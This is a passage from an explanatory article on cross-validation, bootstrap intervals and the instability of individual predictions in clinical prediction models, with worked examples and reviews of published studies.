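3. The analyst squares the difference between the two errors. Part of this difference is chance variation among the patients in the outer fold, so the analyst estimates that part from the variation in their losses and subtracts it.
4. The analyst repeats these steps for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and averages the results.

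The inner cross-validation never uses the patients in the outer fold, so they provide a fair check on its estimate. The impossibility theorem does not apply to this method because it uses more than the results of one ordinary cross-validation run.

In a set of simulations with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, the usual 90% intervals missed the fitted model's error 28% of the time. The scheme's intervals missed it 13% of the time and were about one and a half times as wide. The scheme was less successful on a real dataset, where the model predicted crime rates using a sample of only 50 US communities. Its intervals missed 14% of the time, compared with 24% for the usual ones.

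The main drawback is computing time. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions and about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. This took about ten seconds for their logistic regression, but a neural network that takes an hour to train would need more than a year on one machine. The method also assumes that the score is an average of losses calculated for each patient. This is true of accuracy and the Brier score but not of the AUC, which compares pairs of patients.

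### Valid intervals for stable training procedures

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that an interval almost identical to the one that failed in the 90-patient simulation is valid in large samples. The interval is the mean loss plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the patients' losses divided by √n. It does not use the spread across folds. For accuracy, this is the binomial formula applied to all the patients. With an accuracy of 80% among 300 patients, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points.

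The two results are compatible because they concern different targets and different conditions. Bayle and colleagues target the average true error of the k models fitted in this particular run. If the 300 patients happen to produce five poor models, an error bar for the average over all possible training sets must allow for that bad luck. Bayle and colleagues' error bar doesn't have to, because the higher error of those five models is part of what it estimates. This makes a valid error bar easier to get, but it applies to the five models that the analyst discards.

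The proof also requires the training procedure to be stable. The main condition concerns how much the loss for a new patient changes when one training patient is replaced and the model is retrained, after subtracting the change in the average loss over all patients. The mean square of this difference must be small compared with the patients' random variation divided by n, which usually means it must shrink faster than 1/n as the sample grows. Many standard methods satisfy this condition, including nearest-neighbour methods and some penalised models.

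Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on particle physics and flight delay data, with samples of 700 to 11,000. Coverage was close to 95% for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, all with settings chosen to keep training stable. When they made the neural network and the random forest less stable, their test for comparing two algorithms produced too many false positives, but the intervals for single algorithms still worked well. This is probably because one algorithm's losses vary much more across data points than the difference between two algorithms' losses does, so the same instability affects the single-algorithm intervals less.

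All these samples were at least twice the size of the invented study. Bates and colleagues doubt that the large-sample theory describes small studies with many predictors, where the stability condition may fail. In their linear regression simulation, with 100 observations and 20 predictors, cross-validation estimated the average error of the k fitted models less accurately than it estimated either the average error over all training sets or the error of the final model, so changing the target did not help. The theory of Bayle and colleagues is therefore reassuring for a study of several thousand patients with a heavily penalised model, but much less so for a flexible model trained on 240 patients.

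### Can researchers check stability from their data?

If the validity of the error bar depends on stability, researchers would want to test for stability. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) studies a closely related definition, in which a training procedure is (ε, δ)-stable if removing one random training case changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, removing one case would change a new patient's predicted risk by more than five percentage points at most 10% of the time.

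Mathematicians can prove that simple methods such as nearest neighbours or ridge regression are stable. For more complicated procedures, researchers can only run them on data and observe the results, which Kim and Barber call a black-box test. In their simplest version, the analyst splits the available data into independent datasets of size n, trains on each with and without one case, and records whether the prediction for a new case changes by more than ε. If it does so in few enough datasets, that is evidence of stability.

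Confirming stability at δ = 0.1 with a 5% error rate requires at least 29 independent datasets, even if no prediction changes by more than ε in any of them. With 300 patients in each, that is 8,700 patients. A team with only 300 patients could create more datasets by resampling, but Kim and Barber proved limits that apply to every black-box test that must be valid without assumptions about the data or the procedure, including tests that use resampling.

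*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends this work to cases where computing power is limited. The result is still negative, even when the analyst can see the full formula of every fitted model. When data are limited, the only method that works for every procedure is essentially an exhaustive search over possible datasets.

These results don't show that clinical models are unstable, and a resampling check can still find serious instability. But without further assumptions, a small team cannot confirm from its own data that its training procedure satisfies the condition. A low fold spread cannot confirm it either. Shared error lowers the spread, so agreement between folds may reflect the same dependence that makes the error bar too narrow.

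### How often do researchers ignore the dependence?

Most published studies that test for a difference between models treat the folds as independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of the 1,875 studies that compared model performance, 54% did not clearly report a statistical test or a confidence interval. The team could evaluate the test in 210 studies, and 204 of them used one that assumes independent folds. The problem was equally common in journals with strict methodological policies and in studies that shared their data and code. Several members of the team admitted making the same mistake in earlier work.

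The most common choice was a paired t-test, which applies the usual error bar to the difference between two models in each fold. To measure how often such tests give false positives, Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset, independently shuffled the same share of the outcome labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models had the same expected performance, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive no more than 5% of the time. The team ran this comparison in 420 scenarios, using data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways.

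The false positive rate averaged 19% with one run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 repetitions, and it approached 100% with more. Some researchers enter every patient into the test separately instead of using one average per fold, and this raised the false positive rate further. In the metabolic data, the rate for a single run rose from 24% to 38%.

Zeng and colleagues stress that a flawed test does not make a finding false, because a large difference may remain significant in a valid test. Their false positive rates apply to comparisons between two models, not to the error bar around a single AUC, where the correlation between folds could well be different. Still, both calculations wrongly treat the folds as independent, and both understate the uncertainty when the correlation is positive.

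Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test performed much better, but it still gave significantly too many false positives in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. Under a different way of simulating the data, it kept false positives to the 5% level. Such mixed results are expected, because the correction assumes a fixed correlation, while the true correlation varies from one problem to another.

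### Why repetition improves the mean but ruins the error bar

Eve and colleagues found that many splits make the mean score considerably more precise, and they recommend repeated splitting whenever computing time allows. The earlier finding may make this advice seem mistaken, but the variance formula explains why both findings are correct.

Suppose an analyst makes J random splits and tests on 60 of the 300 patients each time. The formula for the variance of the mean still applies, with J in place of K:

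variance of the mean = ρV + (1 − ρ)V/J

More splits reduce the second term towards zero. The first term does not change, because it comes from the particular 300 patients in the study, and no number of splits will replace them. It sets a floor under the variance. The usual error bar has no such floor. Its expected square is (1 − ρ)V/J, which keeps shrinking towards zero. With a standard deviation of 0.078 for one split and a correlation of 0.2, the formulas give:

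| Number of random splits | True standard error of the mean | Usual error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

Going from five splits to 1,000 lowers the true standard error by about a quarter, but the usual error bar goes from 1.5 times too narrow to about 16 times too narrow. The same problem arises when a researcher compares two models. One of them will nearly always do slightly better on these particular patients by chance. With enough repetitions, the error bar becomes smaller than this chance difference, and the difference becomes statistically significant.

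How much repeating cross-validation reduces the variance of the mean score depends on the training procedure. According to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, K-fold cross-validation starts closer than random splits do to the lowest variance that repetition can reach, because it tests every patient equally often. Repeating it then helps mainly when the predictions depend strongly on which patients are in the training set together. Repetition has an additional benefit for the AUC, because a single run compares only patients in the same fold and new divisions create new pairs.

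Eve and colleagues suggest a way to judge after three splits whether more are worthwhile. The analyst checks whether different models made similar errors on patients who were in the test set more than once. If the errors are similar, further splits will mostly repeat the same information. This check needs a loss for each patient, so it does not work for the AUC.

In experiments by Eve and colleagues, more splits also helped to identify which of two algorithms was better on average, but did not help to confirm the difference with a significance test within a single study.

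### Splitting the data in half to measure the correlation

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP (Split-Half Repeated), which estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. The analyst randomly divides the patients into two halves and runs a separate cross-validation in each, comparing the two models on the same folds. This gives one average difference between the models for each half. The halves share no patients, so the two results are independent, and the gap between them shows how much results vary between groups of patients. The analyst then repeats the division many times. Results from different divisions share many patients, so they are correlated and vary less than independent results would. Comparing the variation across divisions with the variation between halves gives an estimate of the correlation.

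SHARP kept false positives near 5% in almost all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time. It also detected real differences more often than the other valid tests. An older method that repeats two-fold cross-validation five times detected them 28 percentage points less often than SHARP.

However, each model in SHARP trains on less than half of the patients. Bates and colleagues note that this made the error bars from earlier half-sample methods much too wide. Training on fewer patients can also change which model does better, because a flexible model may do worse than a simple one with 120 training patients and better with 240. In a study with 60 outcomes, each half would have 30, and each of its five folds would have only six. Zeng and colleagues suggest Nadeau and Bengio's correction for samples this small, although the correlation it assumes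 may be wrong.

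## What does a bootstrap interval add?

Unlike SHARP, which splits the patients into halves, the bootstrap creates new samples of the full size. In the invented study, it works like this:

1. The analyst draws 300 patients at random from the original 300, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear two or three times in this resample and others not at all.
2. The analyst calculates the statistic of interest, such as the AUC, from the resample.
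3. The analyst repeats this many times, often 1,000.
4. The standard deviation of the 1,000 results is an estimate of the standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

The probability that all 300 draws miss a particular patient is (299/300)³⁰⁰, or about 37%. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the patients, or roughly 190 of the 300. More resamples make the estimated standard error more accurate but not smaller, because they add no patients.

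Papers often say only that they used "1,000 bootstrap resamples", without specifying what the analyst did in step 2. There are three common possibilities, each suited to a different question.

### Resampling patients with the model held fixed

The simplest bootstrap starts with a predicted risk for every test patient. The analyst resamples patients together with their predictions and recalculates the AUC each time, without retraining the model. Like the Hanley-McNeil formula, this captures the chance variation in who is in the test group. This version suits a finished model tested on new patients.

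The method works badly on the patients who supplied the training data. If the sixth model, fitted to all 300 patients, had an AUC of 0.87 on those same patients, the interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.93, but its centre would be too high. Resampling the cross-validated predictions avoids most of this bias, but the interval would still leave out the variation from training because the five models stay the same in every resample.

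### Refitting the model to correct for optimism

Optimism is the amount by which a score measured on the development data exceeds the score on new patients from the same population. Frank Harrell's correction estimates it by repeating the training. Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, set out the steps:

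1. The analyst trains a model on the original patients and calculates its AUC on the same patients. This is the apparent AUC.
2. The analyst draws a resample and trains a new model on it.
3. The analyst calculates the new model's AUC twice, once on the resample and once on the original patients.
4. The first AUC minus the second is the optimism in that resample.
5. The analyst averages the optimism over many resamples and subtracts it from the apparent AUC.

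If the apparent AUC is 0.87 and the two AUCs in step 3 average 0.88 and 0.83, the optimism is 0.05 and the corrected AUC is 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82. As in cross-validation, step 2 must include the whole training procedure, or the correction will leave out the optimism that comes from selecting predictors.

The correction gives a single number, not an interval. Every AUC on the original patients is computed on the same 300 people, so the standard deviation of these AUCs mainly shows the effect of retraining and is not the standard error of that number.

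Harrell's correction also has a weakness. About 190 of the 300 original patients helped to train the model that the analyst tests on them. The corrected AUC can be rewritten as:

corrected AUC = average AUC on the original patients + (apparent AUC − average AUC on the resamples)

A very flexible model may fit every dataset almost perfectly. The two AUCs in brackets are then both close to 1 and cancel out, so the corrected AUC comes mostly from patients the model was trained on.

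The .632 estimator deals with this overlap by testing each model on the patients its resample left out, about 110 in the invented study. The AUC on these patients tends to be too low because each model learned from only about 190 different people. The estimator therefore weights this left-out AUC by 0.632 and the apparent AUC by 0.368. With a left-out AUC of 0.79 and an apparent AUC of 0.87, the result is 0.82.

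These fixed weights fail when overfitting is severe. A useless model that memorises its training data could have an apparent AUC of 1 and a left-out AUC of 0.5, and the .632 estimator would give it 0.68. Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani's .632+ estimator gives the left-out score more weight as overfitting increases:

R = (apparent − left-out) / (apparent − no-information score)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

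.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × apparent + w × left-out

The no-information score is what a model would get if the predictors were unrelated to the outcome. For the AUC, this score is 0.5. For the useless model, R and w are both 1, so the estimate is 0.5, as it should be. In the invented study, R is 0.22 and w is 0.69, and the estimate is still about 0.82.

### Putting an interval around the corrected score

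Noma and colleagues noticed that even leading medical journals often reported a corrected AUC with an interval for the uncorrected one, and they proposed two alternatives.

To build a location-shifted interval, the analyst takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUCs that the refitted models achieve on their own resamples and lowers both by the estimated optimism. This needs no extra computing, but it treats the optimism as if it were known exactly.

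The two-stage interval also allows for the uncertainty in the optimism. The analyst draws a resample, runs the entire optimism correction on it by resampling again, and records the corrected AUC. After many repetitions, the percentiles of the corrected AUCs give the interval. With 2,000 resamples at each stage, this takes four million model fits. Noma and colleagues found that 100 or 200 inner resamples gave almost the same limits, although the outer stage ideally needs more than 1,000.

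They applied the methods to a trial of heart attack treatments, using logistic regression with 17 predictors to predict death within 30 days:

| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong's method, uncorrected | 0.832 | 0.796 to 0.867 |
| Bootstrap, uncorrected | 0.832 | 0.803 to 0.874 |
| Location-shifted, with Harrell's correction | 0.811 | 0.782 to 0.853 |
| Two-stage, with Harrell's correction | 0.811 | 0.782 to 0.858 |

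The intervals differ only modestly here, but they were less reliable in small samples. Noma and colleagues simulated 56 scenarios based on the same trial and compared each interval with the model's AUC in 500,000 new cases. In most scenarios, the uncorrected bootstrap interval contained the true AUC much less than 95% of the time, and DeLong's interval was also too optimistic. The location-shifted interval worked acceptably with at least ten outcomes per candidate predictor. The two-stage interval's coverage was close to 95% except with one outcome per predictor, where only the .632+ version remained reliable. The invented study has 60 outcomes, so it reaches ten per predictor only if it considers six or fewer candidate predictors. The simulations also used plain logistic regression, so they provide little evidence about how the intervals would perform for a neural network.

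The methods capture different sources of variation:

| Method | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model bootstrap | Which patients are in the test group | Variation from training |
| Optimism correction | The average bias of the apparent score | Any measure of uncertainty |
| Location-shifted interval | Variation in the uncorrected score, including retraining | Uncertainty in the correction |
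| Two-stage interval | Variation in the corrected score, including retraining | Differences between this population and others |

### A published interval that is far too narrow

A bootstrap can also produce an interval that measures almost nothing about the patients. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing metagenomic next-generation sequencing in CNS infections*, studied 110 patients with suspected brain infections in Anhui, China. They used the cell count and protein level in spinal fluid to predict whether an expensive genetic test would find a pathogen. The test found one in 62 patients.

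The model's apparent AUC was 0.782. Across 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the mean AUC was 0.770 (standard deviation 0.064), with a reported 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.774. Cao and colleagues wrote that this narrow interval confirmed the model's "consistent performance under repeated sampling".

They do not state how they calculated the interval, but they may have divided 0.064 by √1000, which gives 0.0020, and multiplied by 1.96. The result, 0.004, matches the distance from 0.770 to each limit. If so, the interval shows only how precisely 1,000 resamples estimate the mean score across all possible resamples. With 100,000 resamples of the same 110 patients, it would have narrowed to between 0.7696 and 0.7704.

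The standard deviation of the resamples already estimates the standard error, so it should not be divided again. Multiplying 0.064 by 1.96 gives an interval of roughly 0.645 to 0.895, about 32 times as wide as the published one. This interval is still approximate, because it depends on which patients the models were tested on. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.044 for these patient counts and an interval of about 0.68 to 0.86. By either calculation, the published interval is more than 20 times too narrow.

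The study's other results are consistent with much greater uncertainty. Ten-fold cross-validation gave a mean AUC of 0.773, a standard deviation of 0.184 and an interval of 0.641 to 0.904. These limits fit the usual error bar for ten scores, which is 2.26 times the standard deviation divided by √10. Dividing by √10 understated the uncertainty less than dividing by √1000 did. The large spread across folds is not alarming, because chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.15 with 11 patients per fold.

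Cao and colleagues also tested the model on 40 patients from another campus of their hospital. The AUC was 0.763, almost the same as before, but the interval ran from 0.554 to 0.918, so the model could be anything from barely better than guessing to very good. The reported sensitivity of 77.8% and specificity of 67.7% are possible only if the model correctly classified seven of nine patients with a positive genetic test and 21 of 31 with a negative one. Nine positive patients are too few to establish how well the model ranks patients. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that this group was small and called for larger studies before routine use.

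### How accurate are bootstrap scores and intervals?

Testing refitted models on the original patients can give very misleading scores when there are many more predictors than patients. *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model* (Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 datasets of each size, made up of patients with head and neck cancer. Each patient had four clinical variables and 15,000 measurements of gene activity, and the models predicted recurrence or death.

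Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues describe a "conventional bootstrap" in which the analyst trains a model on each resample and tests it on all the original patients, as in step 3 of Harrell's correction. With 50 to 100 patients, this gave average AUCs of 0.82 to 0.91. On independent patients, the models had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, and even a model with the true coefficients would have reached only 0.82. The results show how much the overlap between training and test patients can inflate the AUC, but they don't directly test Harrell's method because Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues describe no subtraction of optimism.

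The most misleading scores were also among the least variable. With 50 patients, the conventional bootstrap's average AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across the simulated datasets. Five-fold cross-validation was far closer to the truth, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, but its standard deviation was 0.07 to 0.16.

In the study by Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues, the .632+ estimator matched performance on independent patients in small samples and was somewhat low in large ones. With 100 patients, it gave an AUC of 0.50, the same as on independent patients. With 1,000 patients, it gave 0.56, compared with 0.60 on independent patients. Cross-validation did better in the large samples, giving 0.61 with 1,000 patients. These figures only partly support the study's conclusion that .632+ is too pessimistic, especially in small samples. The study measured bias against the model with the true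 coefficients, a standard that no model trained on 50 patients could meet.

The broadest comparison of interval methods is *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* by Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024). They tested 13 methods on 19 prediction problems, most of them simulated, and usually repeated each experiment 500 times. They first removed methods that fell more than ten percentage points short of 95% coverage on average, or whose intervals were more than about twice as wide as necessary. They then compared the rest on how much computation they needed and how they performed at different sample sizes. None of the five methods they judged suitable was a bootstrap method.

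For samples of up to about 100, they recommend Bates and colleagues' scheme or a method that compares results from separate halves of the data. For larger samples, they recommend Nadeau and Bengio's correction with at least 25 random splits, each testing on 10% of the data. Intervals from these methods contained a fitted model's true error about as often as the average error over many training sets, so the difference between those two targets mattered less than theory might suggest.

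This result does not rule out the two-stage bootstrap. To save computing time, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used at most 200 outer and ten inner resamples, far fewer than Noma and colleagues advise. They also left out the AUC, the measure for which Noma and colleagues had reported good results. Still, a method that needs 100,000 model fits to work properly is of little use to a team training neural networks.

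In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested 95% intervals for the AUC on 1,761 real datasets. Roth held out half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether each interval contained the AUC from the held-out half. One method repeated the whole cross-validation on 500 bootstrap resamples. Its intervals contained the held-out AUC 66.9% of the time for logistic regression and only 22.4% for decision trees.

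Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because the half set aside is no larger than the half used for cross-validation and its AUC is about equally uncertain. Even an interval of the right width would contain that AUC only about 83% of the time. The result for logistic regression is therefore less bad than it looks, but the test's uncertainty cannot explain 22.4%.

The result for trees is more likely due to duplicate cases than to the trees' instability, which is Roth's explanation. A resample contains many cases twice or more, and ordinary cross-validation often puts one copy in the training folds and another in the test fold. A decision tree can memorise the training copy and then classify the test copy correctly, which raises the AUC and moves the whole interval too high. In Roth's separate experiments with duplicated data, decision trees were the most affected of six algorithms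 when 10% of cases were duplicated. An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping all copies of a case in the same fold.

### Why resampling cannot replace new patients

Every bootstrap treats the original sample as a stand-in for the population. If the invented hospital treated nobody over 80, no resample will include anyone over 80. If its laboratory measured protein 10% too high, every resample will contain that error, and resampling won't correct a wrong diagnosis in the records either. If only two of the 300 patients had a rare form of the disease, about 13% of resamples will include neither of them, and the rest will include one or both, possibly more than once, but no other patient with that form.

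The analyst must also resample whole patients, not individual scans or blood tests, or the interval will usually be too narrow.

New patients can differ greatly from the original sample, even within one hospital. In the brain infection study, the genetic test was positive in 56% of the original 110 patients but apparently in only nine of the 40 (22.5%) at the other campus. Fewer than one in 10,000 groups of 40 drawn at random from the original patients would have so few positive results. The bootstrap could not have accounted for this difference, because the original sample contained no information about how patients at the other campus would differ.

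## Do steady scores mean steady predictions for each patient?

Everything so far has concerned the AUC, but a patient at the invented hospital would care more about the risk that the model predicts for that patient. This risk can change greatly when the team retrains the model, even if the AUC does not change at all. Suppose two models make predictions for five patients, two of whom went on to have the outcome:

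| Patient | Had the outcome | Risk from model 1 | Risk from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 35% |
| B | Yes | 35% | 80% |
| C | No | 50% | 10% |
| D | No | 10% | 50% |
| E | No | 25% | 25% |

Each model puts five of the six pairs in the right order, so both have an AUC of 0.83. Model 2 swaps the risks of A and B, and those of C and D. Because A and B had the same outcome, as did C and D, the Brier score and the calibration are also identical. Both models predict an average risk of 40%, which is also the share of patients who had the outcome. But if the hospital treats everyone with a risk above 40%, it will treat A and C if it uses model 1, and B and D if it uses model 2.

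Retraining is unlikely to produce such a neat exchange, but it can reorder patients in a similar, less extreme way. In a fold with 12 patients who had the outcome and 48 who did not, rearranging the predicted risks within either group leaves the AUC unchanged. Fold scores also can't show these changes because one run of cross-validation gives each patient only one prediction, so the analyst has no second prediction to compare it with.

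### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the mean predicted risk, the distribution of risks, the risks in subgroups and the risks of individuals. To compare them, they simulated a population in which half of the people have the outcome and a single predictor determines each person's risk. They drew a sample, added ten noise variables unrelated to the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and drops some predictors altogether. They did this 1,000 times for each sample size and applied every model to the same 100,000 people. With 100 people in each training sample, the results were:

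| Level | What should stay similar | Variation between the 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk in the population | 42% to 58% for 95% of models |
| Distribution | How the predicted risks spread from low to high | Noticeably different shapes, and widely scattered calibration curves |
| Subgroup | The average risk of people with a low value of the real predictor | Mostly 10% to 30% |
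| Individual | The predicted risk of one person whose true risk is about 50% | 14% to 85% |

Average predicted risks are steadier than individual ones because errors partly cancel out. A model that exaggerates a predictor's effect overestimates risk for some people and underestimates it for others, but the mean may still be about right. The AUC summarizes only part of the distribution of predicted risks across patients, because it ignores calibration.

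A larger sample helped the averages first. The recommended minimum for this population was 385 people, which is the number needed to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points:

(1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 384.2

With 385 people, the calibration curves and the average gap between estimated and true risks were fairly steady, but the estimated risks for individuals still varied widely. This is expected because the sample-size calculation concerns the precision of the overall risk. Even with 5,000 people, the estimates for someone with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

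The LASSO penalty did not solve the problem. It gave a smaller average error than an ordinary logistic regression with all 11 predictors, but its error generally varied more from one sample to the next.

### Checking a model with the bootstrap

Developers of a real model do not know the true risks and have only one dataset. Riley and Collins therefore use bootstrap resamples in place of new samples:

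1. The analyst uses the original model to predict a risk for every patient in the development data.
2. The analyst draws a bootstrap resample and repeats the whole training procedure on it.
3. The analyst uses the resulting bootstrap model to predict a risk for every original patient.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times and compares each patient's bootstrap predictions with the original one.

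A team that has already applied Harrell's optimism correction has fitted all these models, so it only needs to save their predictions.

A prediction instability plot shows the results, with each patient's original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis. If retraining changed nothing, every point would lie on the diagonal. The analyst can add lines that enclose the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. Riley and Collins avoid calling this range a confidence interval, because that would imply that it probably contains the patient's true risk. A model could give a patient much the same wrong risk every time.

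The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) summarises the scatter. For a patient with an original risk p and risks p₁ to p_B from B bootstrap models:

MAPE = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

If the original model predicts a 20% risk for a patient and four bootstrap models predict 10%, 15%, 25% and 30%, the MAPE is 7.5 percentage points. Despite its name, the MAPE measures distance from the original prediction, not from the truth. Riley and Collins also define a classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the opposite side of a treatment threshold from the original model.

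They tried the check on GUSTO-I, a trial with 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with seven predictors was very stable with all the patients, with an average MAPE of 0.27 points. With a random subset of 300 patients, the average rose to 3 points, and the largest value for any patient was 17. A patient with an original predicted risk of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%. The invented study also has 300 patients, but its predictions should be more stable if it uses a similar model, because it has 60 outcomes and this subset had 21 deaths.

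Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used the same trial to compare the stability of individual risks with that of the AUC. They fitted a LASSO model with eight predictors to 500 patients, 35 of whom died. Its AUC was 0.82, the same as in the invented study. When they applied the bootstrap models to the original 500 patients, 95% of the AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.82. Yet one patient's predicted risk, 20% in the original model, ranged from about 0% to 80% across the bootstrap models. Most patients had much steadier predictions, and the average MAPE was 2.3 points. With the full dataset, the range for a patient at 20% was only 15% to 25%.

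These changes in AUC are small, with a standard deviation of about 0.013, and could hardly have been seen in the spread of fold scores. With seven deaths in each of five folds, test noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.10.

### A feature chosen in 49 of 50 folds

Some clinical researchers now report the bootstrap check. Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026), in *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, studied 49 patients with acromegaly, a hormone disorder usually caused by a pituitary tumour. They used brain-scan measurements to predict who would respond to the standard drugs. A logistic regression with three automatically selected measurements had an AUC of 0.729, and its predicted risks agreed well with the observed response rate on average.

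The individual predictions were much less reassuring. The average MAPE over 1,000 bootstrap models was 17.6 points, and on average 26.3% of the models classified a patient differently from the original model. For six of the 49 patients, most bootstrap models gave a different classification from the original.

The choice of measurements also looked far more stable in cross-validation than in the bootstrap. Ruiz and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, and the procedure selected the same texture measurement in 49 of the 50 folds but in only 50.5% of the bootstrap resamples. The other two measurements in the model appeared in 27.0% and 15.5% of the resamples.

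A likely reason is that cross-validation changes the training data much less than the bootstrap does. Two training sets from the same five-fold run share three quarters of their patients. A bootstrap resample leaves out more than a third of the patients and includes others several times. For a prediction that behaves like a simple average of the training outcomes, repeated five-fold cross-validation would show only about half the variation that new full-size samples would produce, while the bootstrap would show nearly all of it.

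The bootstrap may also exaggerate instability in a sample this small. Riley and Collins warn that an unusual patient can enter a resample more than once and have too much influence. The texture measurement may therefore be more dependable than 50.5% suggests, but 49 out of 50 is almost certainly too optimistic. Ruiz and colleagues recognised that individual predictions were unstable. They expected at least as much instability in their best-scoring model (AUC 0.798), because they had chosen its measurements after seeing which ones the same cross-validation selected most often.

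### Changing only the random seed

Predictions can change even when the training patients stay the same. A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the patients in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Different seeds can produce different models that fit the data about equally well.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures of this variation. Both start from many retrained models that perform about equally well overall:

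- The empirical prediction interval width (ePIW) is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's predicted risks.
- The empirical decision flip rate (eDFR) is the share of all possible pairs of models that disagree about whether the patient's risk reaches the treatment threshold.

If 90 of 100 models recommend treatment and 10 do not, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 18%. An even split gives the maximum of about 50%. The flip rate compares all pairs of models, whereas the classification instability index compares each model with one original model.

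Miller and Blume simulated patients with five predictors, three of which affected the outcome. They trained each kind of model 100 times on new samples, and another 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds. The table gives the average interval width for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, in percentage points:

| Model and number of training patients | New patients each time | Same patients, new seed |
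|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 500 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network, 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 |
| Logistic regression, 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network, 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume describe the variation from seeds as comparable to the variation from new training data. That is fair for the neural network with 5,000 patients, where the seeds alone produced 60% of the width. With 500 patients, they produced only 28%, so the choice of patients mattered much more. The effect of the seed also shrank more slowly as the sample grew, so seeds may still cause a substantial part of the variation that remains with a larger dataset.

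The overall scores barely reflected this. With 500 fixed training patients, the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across seeds, while the predicted risk of a typical patient near the middle of the range varied over nearly 14 points. Decisions were less sensitive than predicted risks. For the same patients, the flip rate was 6.2% across seeds and 39.8% across new samples.

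The zeros in the table depend on the fitting method as well as the kind of model. When Miller and Blume fitted the logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients using small random batches of patients, changing the seed produced intervals of 8.3 points with 500 patients and 10.5 points with 5,000.

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) had earlier found similar effects in hospital records. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, they used data from about 1.6 million people at Stanford to train models that predict emergency admissions, training each model ten times with different seeds. They warned that the standard deviation of the AUC may be inadequate for judging stability, and looked instead at how consistently the models ranked patients, since a care manager may have time to contact only those at the top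 of the list. For diabetes-related admissions, two runs of the neural network ordered about 21% of patient pairs differently, compared with about 5% for logistic regression. However, the neural network ranked patients with chronic lung disease slightly more consistently than logistic regression did.

Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary. Averaging several networks is a better remedy. In the model for all emergency admissions, it reduced the share of differently ordered pairs from about 3.4% to 1.0%. But averaging cannot remove the variation from a small training sample.

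### How many similar patients support a prediction?

A range of predicted risks can be hard to interpret, and *Effective sample size* (2023) suggests expressing it as a number of patients. If a doctor estimated a risk simply by counting outcomes among n similar patients, the variance of that estimate would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size is the n that would make this variance equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

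effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across retrained models. The effective sample size is 0.16 / 0.0064, or 25. The prediction is about as precise as an outcome rate from 25 similar patients, even if the training data included 300. This interpretation assumes that the model is correct, because the formula measures variation, not systematic error.

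For the heart attack patient with a risk of 20%, the range of 0% to 80% implies an effective sample size of about four, if it covers the middle 95% of predictions. The range of 15% to 25% in the full trial implies about 250. Both conversions are rough, especially for the wider range, because it is far from symmetric around 20%.

The same quantity helps to explain why overall scores change so little. If a model is right on average, its expected Brier score for a patient is:

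p(1 − p) + variance of the predicted risk

With an effective sample size of 25, variance in a patient's predicted risk adds only 4% to the score. Most of the score comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, so the score changes little even when the predicted risk varies widely.

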